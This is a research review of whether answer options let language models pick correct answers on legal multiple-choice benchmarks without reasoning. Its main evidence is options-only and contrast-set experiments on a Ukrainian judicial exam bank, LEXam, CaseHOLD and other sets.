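# Do answer options let language models match instead of reason on legal multiple-choice questions?

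## Legal multiple-choice questions and the ways a model can answer them

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers usually test a model on law with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Many legal benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, often from bar examinations, university courses or tests for judges. A model can answer such a question by deriving the answer from the facts and the rule, or by picking the option that looks most like correct law. A right answer earns the same point either way, so a high score may reflect legal reasoning, matching or both.

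An item consists of a stem, which gives the facts and the question, and a set of options. The key is the option that the examiner marks as correct, and the distractors are the other options. The chance level is the average accuracy of blind guessing, which is 25% with four options, 20% with five and about 3% with 32. Some of the models in this research are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace reads like a record of how the model reached its choice, but it may not be accurate.

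### Why tests offer a list

Multiple-choice questions are used mainly because they are easy to grade. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a grader of free-text answers has to decide whether a given text is one of them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes multiple choice as a way around that problem, though it discusses benchmarks in general, not legal ones. The examiner fixes one correct option in advance, and a computer only has to compare letters. However, this changes the model's task from producing a correct answer to separating one from several wrong ones.

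Most legal benchmarks use closed formats because grading them is exact and cheap, according to Nagl (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers. Nagl adds that these formats measure something different from written analysis. Lawyers and courts have to write that analysis from a file, and often more than one result is defensible. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that practitioners also have to look up authority, and whether a provision applies depends on the jurisdiction and the date. Some legal decisions are a choice from a short closed list, such as whether a regulation permits or prohibits a transfer of personal data. But lawyers rarely get four candidate provisions with a guarantee that one is right.

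Answer options can remove the step of finding the relevant law, as they do in the Saudi benchmark *ALARB*. Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) first tried to retrieve the articles relevant to a commercial case by searching all of eight statutes and their regulations, about 2,400 articles, by similarity of meaning. The results were so poor that they switched to a simpler task, in which a model chooses the right article out of four. A computer can grade that task easily, but it doesn't test whether a model can find the candidate articles, the step at which the search had failed.

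### One question about a child's legal capacity

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studies the official question bank for candidates for Ukraine's appellate courts, and prints one item from it in full. The stem is a single line: which acts may a natural person under 14 perform independently? In English the options are:

- A: exercise property rights in protected intellectual-property results
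- B: dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name
- C: perform minor everyday transactions (the key)
- D: perform various everyday transactions

A model can arrive at C in at least four ways. The crudest is to use a surface cue, a property of the options unrelated to law, such as length or position. Choosing by length fails on this item, because in the Ukrainian original A is the longest option and D is the shortest, by one letter. A model that tends to pick a certain position, whatever the option there, would be right only if that position were C. Over the whole bank of 11,990 items, such rules do slightly better than chance: 28.9% for always choosing A, 27.8% for choosing the longest option and 30.1% for choosing the option with the most words.

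Matching the options to the stem helps more. The stem contains the verb *вчиняти* ("perform"), and C and D both begin with it. A model that favours shared words would rule out A and B but still have to guess between C and D.

A model can also look for the option that reads like real law. Under Article 31 of Ukraine's Civil Code, a child under 14 may carry out minor everyday transactions and exercise personal non-property rights in the results of intellectual work. Option D has "various" (*різні*) where the code has "minor" (*дрібні*), and option A has "property" where the code has "personal non-property". Someone who knows the wording of the article can rule out both.

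Option B correctly states the law for someone slightly older than the person in the question. *The Vulnerable in Ukraine*, an English summary of the rules by Notaries of Europe, explains that under Article 32 minors aged 14 to 18 may open a bank deposit and manage the money in it. Ovcharov writes that telling the options apart requires knowing the code, not reading the question. That is right about D but seems too strong for B, which only the stem rules out.

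Finally, a model can apply the code to the question. The person is under 14, so Article 31 applies, not Article 32. A minor everyday transaction must meet the child's daily needs, suit the child's stage of development and involve something of low value. Chuguiv Gromada's *Civil capacity*, a page from a Ukrainian local authority, gives buying goods in a shop as an example. B therefore grants a right too early, D omits the restriction to minor transactions, and A concerns the wrong kind of right, which leaves C.

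A model can also combine these routes. It can use the shared verb to narrow the options to C and D, then use its knowledge of the code's wording to rule out D. It would then reach the correct answer using some real legal knowledge, but without using the child's age.

### What counts as reasoning

American law schools teach a standard form of legal analysis called IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks, describes the steps. The lawyer identifies the legal issue that the facts raise, recalls the rule that governs it, applies the rule by working out which facts matter under it, and states the outcome. Principled reasoning means going through these steps. In a system built on codes, such as Ukraine's, the older legal syllogism is much the same, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compares the two. In the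 syllogism, the rule is the major premise, the facts supply the minor premise, and the judgment is the conclusion.

*MASLegalBench* (2025) stresses that every IRAC step relies on the facts. This suggests, as a rough criterion, that a model is not reasoning in this sense if it would choose the same option for the same reasons without seeing the stem, however much law it knows.

Guha and colleagues give the example of a company called BusinessMart, which sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A court has to determine its principal place of business. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, that is the place from which the senior officers direct the company, so the answer is California. If this became a multiple-choice item with four states as options, a model would have no correct legal statement to recognise, because "California"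 by itself is neither good nor bad law. The Ukrainian item, by contrast, has no story in its stem, mostly tests recall of a rule, and has full legal statements as options.

The rival explanation for a correct choice is semantic matching, which means choosing an option because its wording or meaning resembles the stem, or resembles correct law, without deriving the answer. Matching and reasoning overlap, though, because recognising real law counts as matching under this definition but takes legal knowledge, sometimes in fine detail. Noticing that "various" should be "minor" takes more such knowledge than noticing a repeated verb. A model can also reason, in a sense, about the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models shown only the options often wrote traces that went beyond simple cues, though its tests were general, not legal.

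Results from Brazilian bar questions suggest that choosing the correct option is weak evidence of legal reasoning. *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, by Calais, Santos and colleagues, tested 17 models on 3,123 of these questions. It then repeated each question with progressively more of an expert solution attached, starting with the facts and adding the issue, the rules, the application and the conclusion in turn. When models got credit only for questions they answered correctly at every stage, the scores of mid-sized models dropped by up to 30 percentage points, because they had answered some questions correctly at first but got them wrong after parts of the expert solution were added.

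### Changing the item to tell the routes apart

A model can choose the same letter by any of these routes, so researchers alter the item and see whether the model's choice changes. These alterations affect two kinds of option differently. A self-contained option, like those in the Ukrainian item, states a full legal proposition that a reader can judge without the stem. A reference-style option, such as "i and iii", only points to statements in the stem. Some experiments also use a None option, which states that no other option is correct.

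| Change to the item | Expected if the model matches | Expected if the model reasons | When both give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question hidden | Above chance | Chance | Reference-style options: both at chance |
| Question changed so that another option is correct | Choice stays where it was | Choice moves to the new key | The new wording also points to the new key |
| Options hidden | Score falls steeply | Score roughly holds | The model has memorised the answer |
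| Options added | Score falls, most of all with close distractors | Score falls only because lucky guesses get rarer | The added options are far-fetched |
| Key removed, None option added | Picks the nearest distractor | Picks the None option | No remaining option looks like law |

A model's options-only accuracy is the share of items it gets right with the question hidden. Ovcharov found that a few strong models scored well above chance on this measure. Such a score shows that the items can be solved by matching, but Chandak and colleagues note that a model does not necessarily solve them that way when it can also see the question. A model that reasons well on the full item may still recognise real law when it sees only the options.

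Changing the question requires checking the law. If the Ukrainian stem asked about a fifteen-year-old, B would become true, but C would stay true, because older minors keep the rights of younger ones. A would become at least arguable, since Article 32 also gives older minors rights over their creative work. Changing only the age would therefore leave the item with two or three defensible answers.

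Free-answer accuracy, the share of items a model gets right with the options hidden, can be low because the answer key excludes legally correct answers. For example, Article 31 lists two kinds of act, but the key names only one. A model that saw no options and answered with the child's personal rights in creative work would be legally correct but marked wrong. Hiding the options can also raise accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models improved substantially without options on theory-of-mind tests, which are about what characters in a story believe, not about law. Without options, the score of Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, fell from 0.557 to 0.510 on these tests.

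Adding options lowers the expected score of any model that guesses on some questions, because each guess is less likely to be right. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among n options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. With k = 0.6, the expected score falls from 70% with four options to about 61% with 32. Only a larger drop suggests that the original distractors were too easy to dismiss.

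If a None option replaced C, the correct answer to the Ukrainian item, None would be correct, but D would be tempting because it differs from C by one word. Molfetta and colleagues run this kind of test, replacing the correct answer with a None option. In another version, the model has to identify all the wrong options instead of the right one, so finding a single best fit is not enough.

### The legal test sets

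The legal evidence comes largely from seven sets of questions:

- UA-JudgeExam is the Ukrainian bank of 11,990 four-option items with official keys.
- LEXam comes from Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, who turned 340 law exams from the University of Zurich into 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions with 4 to 32 options.
- CaseHOLD comes from Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, and has 53,137 items, each a passage from a US court decision with a gap and five holdings (statements of what a court decided) to fill it.
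- MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, has three law subjects: Professional Law, Jurisprudence and International Law.
- LEGAL-LINK-EU is Molfetta and colleagues' set of 1,127 machine-written items on how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it.
- PrivaCI-Bench comes from Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, and combines 6,351 cases to classify as permitted, prohibited or not applicable under privacy and AI law with 147,840 four-option questions about the context of such cases.
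- ALARB contains 13,344 Saudi commercial cases, and its multiple-choice task is to pick the article that the court cited from among four.

These datasets differ in which ways of answering they allow. All of LEXam's four-option items use reference-style options, so a model that sees only the options has no law to recognise. In CaseHOLD every distractor is a real holding from another case, and in ALARB every distractor is another real article of a statute, so recognising real law does not identify the correct answer. A model may still be able to identify it by its resemblance to the stem. In the sample item that Zheng and colleagues print, the gap follows a citation to a case called *CommScope*, and only the correct one of the five holdings mentions a CommScope trademark.

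## Hiding the question and showing only the options

In the simplest alteration of a multiple-choice item, the evaluator deletes the question and asks the model to choose from the options alone. If the model scores clearly above chance over many items, the options contain clues to the correct answer.

### Origins in general question answering

Hiding part of the input is a test older than today's language models. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In 2018, researchers trained programs on the second sentence alone and found that the programs could exploit patterns in how people had written it. Those programs had to learn the patterns from training examples, but *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed that general language models could do something similar with multiple-choice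 questions after seeing only 5 to 25 sample items in the prompt.

One study gave four open models only the answer options from three general benchmarks: ARC (science), HellaSwag (common sense) and MMLU. The models did better than always picking the letter that is most often correct in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 0.585, about 0.33 higher than that method. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped the models pick the correct ones.

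Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was that the models had memorised the test. They showed the models each question but either replaced all four options with the correct answer or left them blank, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. The models rarely beat the program that always picks the most frequent letter.

Another possible explanation was that some options look right or wrong on their own, for instance because they contain "always". The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. To make the results comparable, they gave a model a third of a point if it called three options true, including the correct one. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they also compare options. Results on HellaSwag varied by model.

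The last explanation was that a model can infer the missing question. Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as choosing an option directly. In one ARC item, the options described rubber as a transmitter, a nonconductor, a conductor, or something that helps to ground electricians. Falcon guessed that the question was why people who work with electrical equipment wear rubber-soled shoes. The real question was why electricians wear rubber boots and gloves. The researchers examined 43 ARC items for which LLaMA-2 had picked the correct option and written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of them, its question had the same meaning as the original.

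Newer models can do this with specialist material too. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, reports that the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden questions from the four options.

The Ukrainian item on children's legal capacity shows how this could work in law. Someone who knows the code would recognise minor everyday transactions and bank deposits as topics from the rules on minors, and could infer that the question is about a child, though not the child's age. The correct answer, minor everyday transactions, would then be the safest choice because it holds at any age under 18. This takes legal knowledge and some inference, so an above-chance score with the question hidden need not come from a shallow trick.

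A related approach measures how much the question changes a model's preferences. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) estimated that differences between the options had more influence than the question on 20–60% of open models' choices. These results also came from general benchmarks.

### The Ukrainian judicial exam

The most detailed legal evidence comes from Ovcharov, who ran the options-only test on all 11,990 items in the Ukrainian bank. Ovcharov told the model that the four options belonged to a hidden legal question and asked for the letter of the one most likely to be correct. The first model tested was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which received every item eight times, with the options shuffled each time.

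Haiku picked the key in 38.3% of these trials, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Because the options were shuffled, the key was equally likely to be in any slot, so a model that always picks B, or has any other position habit, would be right a quarter of the time. Position habits therefore can't explain the extra 13.3 percentage points.

Haiku's correct answers were concentrated in certain items. It got 1,419 items (11.8%) right in all eight orders and 3,517 (29.3%) wrong in all eight. Random guessing would get an expected 0.2 items right in all eight orders and about 10% of items wrong in all eight. The program drew each order independently from the 24 possible orders, so some were repeats, but allowing for that raises the expected 0.2 only to 0.7.

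However, the comparison with 0.2 does not show whether Haiku tended to prefer the legally correct option. A model that chose the same one of the four options in every order, for reasons unrelated to the law, would get about 25% of items right all eight times and 75% wrong all eight times. The 1,419 items show that Haiku was responding to what the options said rather than to their position. The evidence that its preferences leaned towards correct law is the average of 0.383.

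One fix is to delete the items that a model can answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov's filter removed every item that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of the eight option orders, which would happen 2.7% of the time by random guessing. It also removed nine items for which Haiku gave too few readable answers. This left 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank. The share kept ranged from 61.4% in general legal knowledge to 74.3% in administrative law.

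Haiku scored 0.204 on the remaining items with the question hidden. This is below chance because the filter removed items where Haiku's preferred option was correct and kept those where it was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 0.515 on the same items, also with the question hidden.

### Subtracting the position habit

The scores on the filtered set, unlike Haiku's 0.383, need correcting for answer position, because a model that favours A will beat 25% even if it ignores the text. Ovcharov showed the other models each item once, in its printed order, and the correct answer in the filtered set is A in 29.0% of items, B in 24.5%, C in 24.1% and D in 22.3%.

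The correction estimates what the model would score if its choice of slot had no connection to where the key was. In that case, the chance that it picks A on an item whose key is at A is the share of its answers that are A multiplied by the share of keys at A. The same goes for the other slots, and adding the four products gives the expected score:

habit score = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + a₄g₄

Here a₁ to a₄ are the shares of the model's answers in slots A to D, and g₁ to g₄ are the shares of correct answers in those slots. The excess is the model's options-only accuracy minus this habit score.

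Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B shows why this is necessary. It chose A on 92% of items, B on almost none, C on 7% and D on 1%, so its habit score is

0.92 × 0.290 + 0.00 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

With unrounded shares, the result is 0.287. Llama scored 0.292, so its excess is 0.005. Llama mostly just answered A, so its higher uncorrected score doesn't show that it was better at finding the correct answer than DeepSeek R1, a much more capable reasoning model that scored 0.257.

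The correction can also work in a model's favour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D on 42% of items and A on only 8%, although the correct answer is most often A and least often D. Guessing with these letter preferences would score 0.238, so comparing the model's raw score with 0.25 slightly understates what it got from the options.

Ovcharov tested 12 models besides Haiku in August 2026, then five more and a control model in November. Four had a large excess. These are the results for nine of the models, all on the filtered set:

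| Model | Options-only accuracy | Habit score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.257 | 0.242 | +0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
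| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 0.232 | 0.246 | −0.014 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, used for the filter) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

A model that recognised the key in a share k of items and guessed on the rest would score k + (1 − k)/4. For GPT-5.6's score of 0.515, k is about 0.35, which is higher than its excess over chance of 0.265. Under this simple assumption, GPT-5.6 could identify the key from the options alone in roughly a third of the filtered items, and Sonnet 4.6 in about a tenth. These conversions are only rough, because real models probably have partial knowledge of many items, such as being able to rule out two options.

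GPT-5.6 also did much better with the question than without it. On a sample of 400 filtered items, it scored 0.958 on the full version. The options could account for more than half of that score, but not all of it.

### Forcing the key into each slot

The habit correction relies on an average over the whole set. Ovcharov checked it with a second experiment on 400 filtered items and three models. Each model answered every item four times, again without the question, with the key in a different one of the four slots each time and the distractors in the same relative order.

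Suppose a model ignores the content of the options and picks slot A with probability q₁, B with q₂, C with q₃ and D with q₄. Its accuracy is then q₁ when the correct answer is at A, q₂ when it is at B, and so on. These four accuracies add up to one because the model always picks one of the four slots, so their average is 0.25 even if the model strongly favours some slots. A total clearly above one means that the content of the options is drawing the model towards the correct answer.

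Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 0.271 (total 1.085), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.239 to 0.304, which is consistent with chance. Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 0.36 (total 1.427) and GPT-5.6 averaged about 0.50 (total 2.009).

Sonnet strongly preferred some slots but also used the content of the options. It chose A on 7.7% of items and D on 45.0%, but it was right on 12.2% of items when the key was at A and 65.0% when the key was at D. Both accuracies are higher than its slot preference alone would produce. Either accuracy would be misleading on its own, since the result at D suggests that Sonnet recognised most of the keys and the result at A suggests that it did worse than random guessing. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference and scored close to 0.50 at every slot.

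Shuffling the options, a common remedy for position bias, therefore does not reduce this problem. It stops a model from scoring higher by favoring a certain position, but an option that reads like correct law will still read that way wherever it appears.

However, a total of one would not prove that a model ignores the content. A model with strong preferences among the options would also have a total near one if those preferences were right no more often than chance. The test only detects preferences that favour the correct answer, which are the ones that matter for the benchmark.

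### Why the filter did not transfer

Most of the items that the filter rejected because Haiku could answer them without the question were also easy for models from other companies. On a sample of 200 rejected items, 11 of the 12 other models in the August test scored between 0.518 and 0.789 without the question. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, with its fixed preference for A.

The filter missed the items that only stronger models could answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 scored 0.789 on the rejected sample and 0.515 on the items that the filter kept. Weighting the two groups by size gives an options-only accuracy of about 0.60 on the whole bank, so removing almost a third of the bank lowered the model's score by only around 0.09.

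The same arithmetic gives higher estimates for the weaker models on the whole bank. Nova Pro appears to have no excess on the filtered set, where it scored 0.232, but it scored 0.645 on the rejected sample. Together these imply about 0.37 on the whole bank, close to Haiku's 0.383. Eight of the other models without a large excess in August have estimates between roughly 0.32 and 0.39. The estimates are rough because the rejected sample is small, but they suggest that the options in the original bank could give most of the models some information about the answer. The finding that most models have almost no excess applies to the filtered set, after filtering with Haiku had removed the easiest items.

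Part of their low score on that set also comes from resembling Haiku. The filter kept items on which Haiku tended to pick a distractor, and a model with similar preferences would often pick the same one. Ovcharov compared the models' options-only choices with Haiku's on each item and found that ten of the 12 agreed with Haiku on 42–53% of items, compared with about 25% expected from unrelated choices. Models that agreed more with Haiku tended to have a larger gap between the rejected and the kept items, with a correlation of 0.892. But most of that correlation depends on Llama 3.1 8B, which was not really reading the options. Without it, the correlation is 0.577 over 11 models. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku on 34.9% of items, less than any other model that read the options, and lost less from the filter than any of them.

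Something similar happened outside law with GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag meant to exclude its flawed items. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the answer from the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original HellaSwag. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the same model scored 23% when prompted with only the options and 41% after training, where chance is 10%.

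An options-only score is therefore a lower bound on how well models can answer from the options alone, because it comes from one model and one procedure. A stronger or specially trained model may find more cues. Nobody has reported this kind of training on the Ukrainian bank, so the models with no excess there might still learn to find cues in the filtered items.

Ovcharov suggests that the problem will grow as models improve. In the August test, models that did better on full questions also tended to do better with the question hidden. The correlation was 0.813 when the two scores came from separate sets of items. But it rests mostly on GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because the other nine models all had options-only scores within 0.032 of each other, so Ovcharov presents the prediction as a conjecture. The direct finding is narrower and doesn't depend on the correlation. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1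 Pro still scored well above chance from the options alone on a bank that one model had filtered down to below-chance performance.

### Is it copied statute text?

One possible explanation is that examiners copy the correct option from a statute and make up the rest. A model that had memorised Ukrainian legislation could then pick the option it had seen before. Ovcharov tested whether a plain text search could pick out the correct option, by searching 280,059 current editions of Ukrainian legislation for about the first twelve words of each option.

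It found the correct option verbatim in 58.0% of items and the average wrong option in 43.8%. In 19.6% of items it found exactly one of the four options, and that option was correct in 65.1% of those items. Multiplying the last two rates gives an accuracy of 12.8%, well below chance, so Ovcharov concludes that the models aren't relying on quotation.

That figure understates the search's performance, however, because it counts as wrong every item where the program found no match or several, while the language models had to choose an option. If the program guessed at random on the remaining 80.4% of items, it would gain another 0.201 and score about 0.33. On the 8,024 items whose options all have at least three words, it scores 0.172, or about 0.36 with guessing. Haiku's 0.383 on the whole bank is not far above this. Copied text is therefore a more useful cue than the published comparison suggests.

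The models didn't do consistently better on items with copied keys, which is the better evidence against quotation. In a pilot sample of about 200 items, Haiku scored 0.433 when the key was in a statute word for word and 0.347 when it wasn't, while Sonnet scored 0.366 and 0.414. These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. But simple copying is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6's 0.515 on the filtered set, since even a search with guessing reaches only about 0.36 before any filtering.

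The search distinguishes remembering exact wording from having a general sense of what valid law looks like. Either would let a model choose an answer without seeing the question.

Another possible explanation was negative questions, such as "which of these is not a ground for appeal?", where the key is the odd one out. In the pilot, Sonnet scored 0.250 on 36 such items and 0.416 on the 161 others. This doesn't support the explanation, but 36 items are too few to rule it out.

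### Is it memory of the exam?

Ukraine published the bank and its answers on 15 July 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. Those models might then reproduce a memorized answer without evaluating the options. Ovcharov checked for this in two ways.

The first control was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose training data reportedly end in October 2023, too early to include the bank. It had an excess of only 0.012, which would fit the memory explanation. But GPT-4o is also much weaker than GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it might have done just as badly even if its training data had included the bank.

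In the second test, the model had to write out a distractor that had been hidden from it. Examiners make up the distractors, so a model that reproduces one almost exactly has probably seen the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this on 8.6% of the 406 suitable items, GPT-5.4 on 6.4% and GPT-4o on 1.0%. However, GPT-4o refused most of the requests, and its rate was 5.1% on those it answered. GPT-4o had supposedly never seen the question bank, so some distractors may be easy to guess from the other options.

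Gemini and GPT-5.4 may therefore have had some exposure to the exam. If that explained their excess, they should have done better without the question on items whose distractors they could reproduce than on the others. But among 309 filtered items, accuracy on the reproduced ones was 0.033 lower for Gemini (95% interval −0.20 to +0.14) and 0.053 lower for GPT-5.4 (95% interval −0.24 to +0.14).

Those intervals are wide, but memory of this kind is still unlikely to explain much. Even if Gemini gained 0.14 on every item it could reproduce, and these were 8.6% of the set, its total score would rise by about 0.012, compared with an excess of 0.240. The test can't exclude a weaker kind of memory, in which a model recognizes the correct option but couldn't write out the distractors. It also didn't include GPT-5.6, the model with the largest excess. Ovcharov writes that a model as strong as these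 but trained before July 2024 would settle the matter, and that none was available.

### Is it the way the test was run?

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers, so Ovcharov repeated the options-only test on 400 filtered items with five different wordings. One left out the word "legal", one gave the instruction in English, and one described the task as guessing. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.463 and 0.524, Sonnet 4.6 between 0.310 and 0.343, and Nova Pro between 0.220 and 0.265. Leaving out "legal" lowered the GPT-5.6 and Sonnet scores by about 0.03 each, so naming the field helps slightly. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet still scored above chance with all five wordings, and Nova Pro never scored clearly above it.

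Changing the option labels made little difference either. GPT-5.6 scored 0.524 with the original Latin letters, 0.519 with Cyrillic letters and 0.507 with digits. Sonnet's scores were 0.343, 0.360 and 0.347. Sonnet also avoided the first slot almost equally whatever its label, which suggests that it was avoiding the position rather than the letter A.

In November, Ovcharov reran Haiku and Sonnet on all 8,128 items through a different service. Each model changed its answer on about one item in fifteen, but its overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.002.

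### Does reasoning help without a question?

GPT-5.6 is a reasoning model, and its developer doesn't let users switch the reasoning off. Its high score could therefore come from thinking about the options for longer. Ovcharov couldn't make GPT-5.6 reason less, and instead made other models reason more.

When Sonnet 4.6 was told to reason step by step, its average output rose from 4 to 619 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 400 filtered items, its options-only accuracy rose from 0.343 to 0.388, a difference small enough to be noise. With the question visible, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 0.738 to 0.805, a statistically significant gain. Turning on Sonnet's built-in thinking mode left its options-only accuracy at 0.343, but this is weak evidence about the effect of thinking because the model barely used the mode, writing 59 tokens on average. Nova Pro's options-only accuracy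 fell from 0.255 to 0.228 with step-by-step reasoning.

DeepSeek R1's score is evidence that long reasoning isn't enough to find the correct options. The model wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per item, and scored 0.231 on the same 400 items when it had enough room to finish. Sonnet had an excess even when it replied with only a letter, so a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to find some of the correct options.

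Ovcharov concludes that reasoning before answering is neither necessary nor sufficient, which seems right. The added remark that without a question there is nothing to reason towards goes too far, because Balepur and colleagues showed that a model can reason towards the missing question. On the 385 filtered items that it completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 0.060 higher at its default level of thinking than at the low setting used in the main test (95% interval 0.016 to 0.104), so the gain is unlikely to be noise. Sonnet's gain was similar, at 0.045, but a sample of 400 items may have been too small to confirm it. More reasoning probably helps some strong models a little, but the differences between models are far larger.

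### What remains open

Nobody has given lawyers the Ukrainian options without the questions. If lawyers also scored around 0.38 or 0.50, the result would mainly reflect how examiners write distractors. If they scored near chance, the models would be using something that people don't notice.

The closest human results come from a pilot study, WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge*. Twelve technology students answered AI-written questions on nursing or elementary education, and half of the questions had the stem removed. Most of the students knew little about these subjects, but the group got 67.1% right overall, compared with 33.3% by chance, and hiding the stem made little difference. People can exploit badly written options too, but the sample was tiny, the questions weren't legal, and the pilot tested an unfinished question generator.

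Bonner, in *A Think-Aloud Approach to Understanding Performance on the Multistate Bar Examination*, asked 25 law graduates to think aloud as they answered nine complete questions from a US bar exam. Those who devoted more of their thinking to applying legal principles did better on these and 39 further questions. Test-taking strategies, such as eliminating options or looking for clues in the wording, made up only 5% of what the graduates said and did not significantly predict their scores. Nine questions is a small sample, and those chosen had separated strong candidates from weak ones especially well. Still, the results suggest that test-takers may not use cues in the options much when they can see the question. The options-only test can't show whether this is also true of models.

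It is also unclear how common the problem is in other legal exams. The Ukrainian results come from one question bank, and there was no leak by the same method in LEXam's four-option items, which use reference-style options. Many professional exams use self-contained options like the Ukrainian ones, but their distractors may be better or worse.

The filter's failure was also shown with only one filtering model, Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model or a group of models might have left a cleaner set. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in general multiple-choice benchmarks, uses a majority vote of three strong models that answer without seeing the question. Its tests with single models gave broadly similar results, but with noise specific to each model. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will survive, but has not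 tested this on the Ukrainian bank. Replacing the distractors with real law from other items did not give a neutral set either, because Sonnet's score fell well below chance.

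## Keeping the options and changing the question

A model that can pick the correct option without the question may use the question when it is given one. GPT-5.6's high options-only score on the Ukrainian exam therefore doesn't show how it answered the same items when the question was included. It may have applied the code to the question, or chosen the option that looked right without it.

A more direct test keeps the options and changes the stem so that another option becomes correct. Researchers call a collection of such pairs of original and changed questions a contrast set. A model that ignores the stem and always picks the same option can get at most one question in each pair right, so it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct. A model that guesses at random among four options will get both right one time in 16.

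### Contrast sets from existing questions

Writing new questions for old options is slow, and questions written by a language model may introduce biases of their own. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, avoided both problems by searching 7,611 questions from six commonsense datasets for pairs in which each question's correct answer matched one of the other's distractors. For example, one question might have "rain" as its correct answer and "the sun" as a distractor, and the other the reverse. Those two answers then became the options for both questions. A program judged whether two answers meant nearly the same thing, and a matching algorithm found the largest set of pairs that used no question twice, which gave 820 questions.

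Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 open models from the LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi families. They ranked the models by accuracy on the original questions and again on the contrast set, with the question visible both times. A model that owed its rank to shortcuts in the options should have dropped in the second ranking, but none dropped much. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are in the same order, was 0.88 with five sample items in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so about four pairs changed order with five sample items and about three with ten. The researchers concluded that the models' ranks did not come mainly from their ability to answer without the question.

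However, that conclusion is about the models' ranks. If all 12 models relied on the options to the same extent, they would lose accuracy on the contrast set and their order would stay the same. The absolute scores are also hard to compare, because the contrast set has two options per question and the original datasets have up to eight.

Despite this result, the same two researchers, Balepur and Rudinger, still listed shortcuts among the flaws of multiple-choice datasets in a 2025 paper with Boyd-Graber, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* The three argued for formats in which models write and explain their answers.

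Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a related test on newer models, using general, medical and financial questions. Each model rewrote a question so that a neighbouring option became correct, without changing the options, and then answered the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.47, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26. With four options, 0.47 means choosing the intended option about 60% of the time. These scores are surprisingly low for strong models, but they don't show that the models ignored the question, because a model may have written a faulty question and then answered it correctly. The samples were also small, with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.21, so the differences between models may be noise.

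### Measuring how much the question contributes

Cho and colleagues developed a measure that needs no new questions. It compares the probability that a model gives an option x when it sees the question Q and the options C with the probability when it sees only the options. The logarithm of the second probability is the options' contribution to the score, and the change after adding the question is the question's contribution:

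log P(x | Q, C) = log P(x | C) + [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)]

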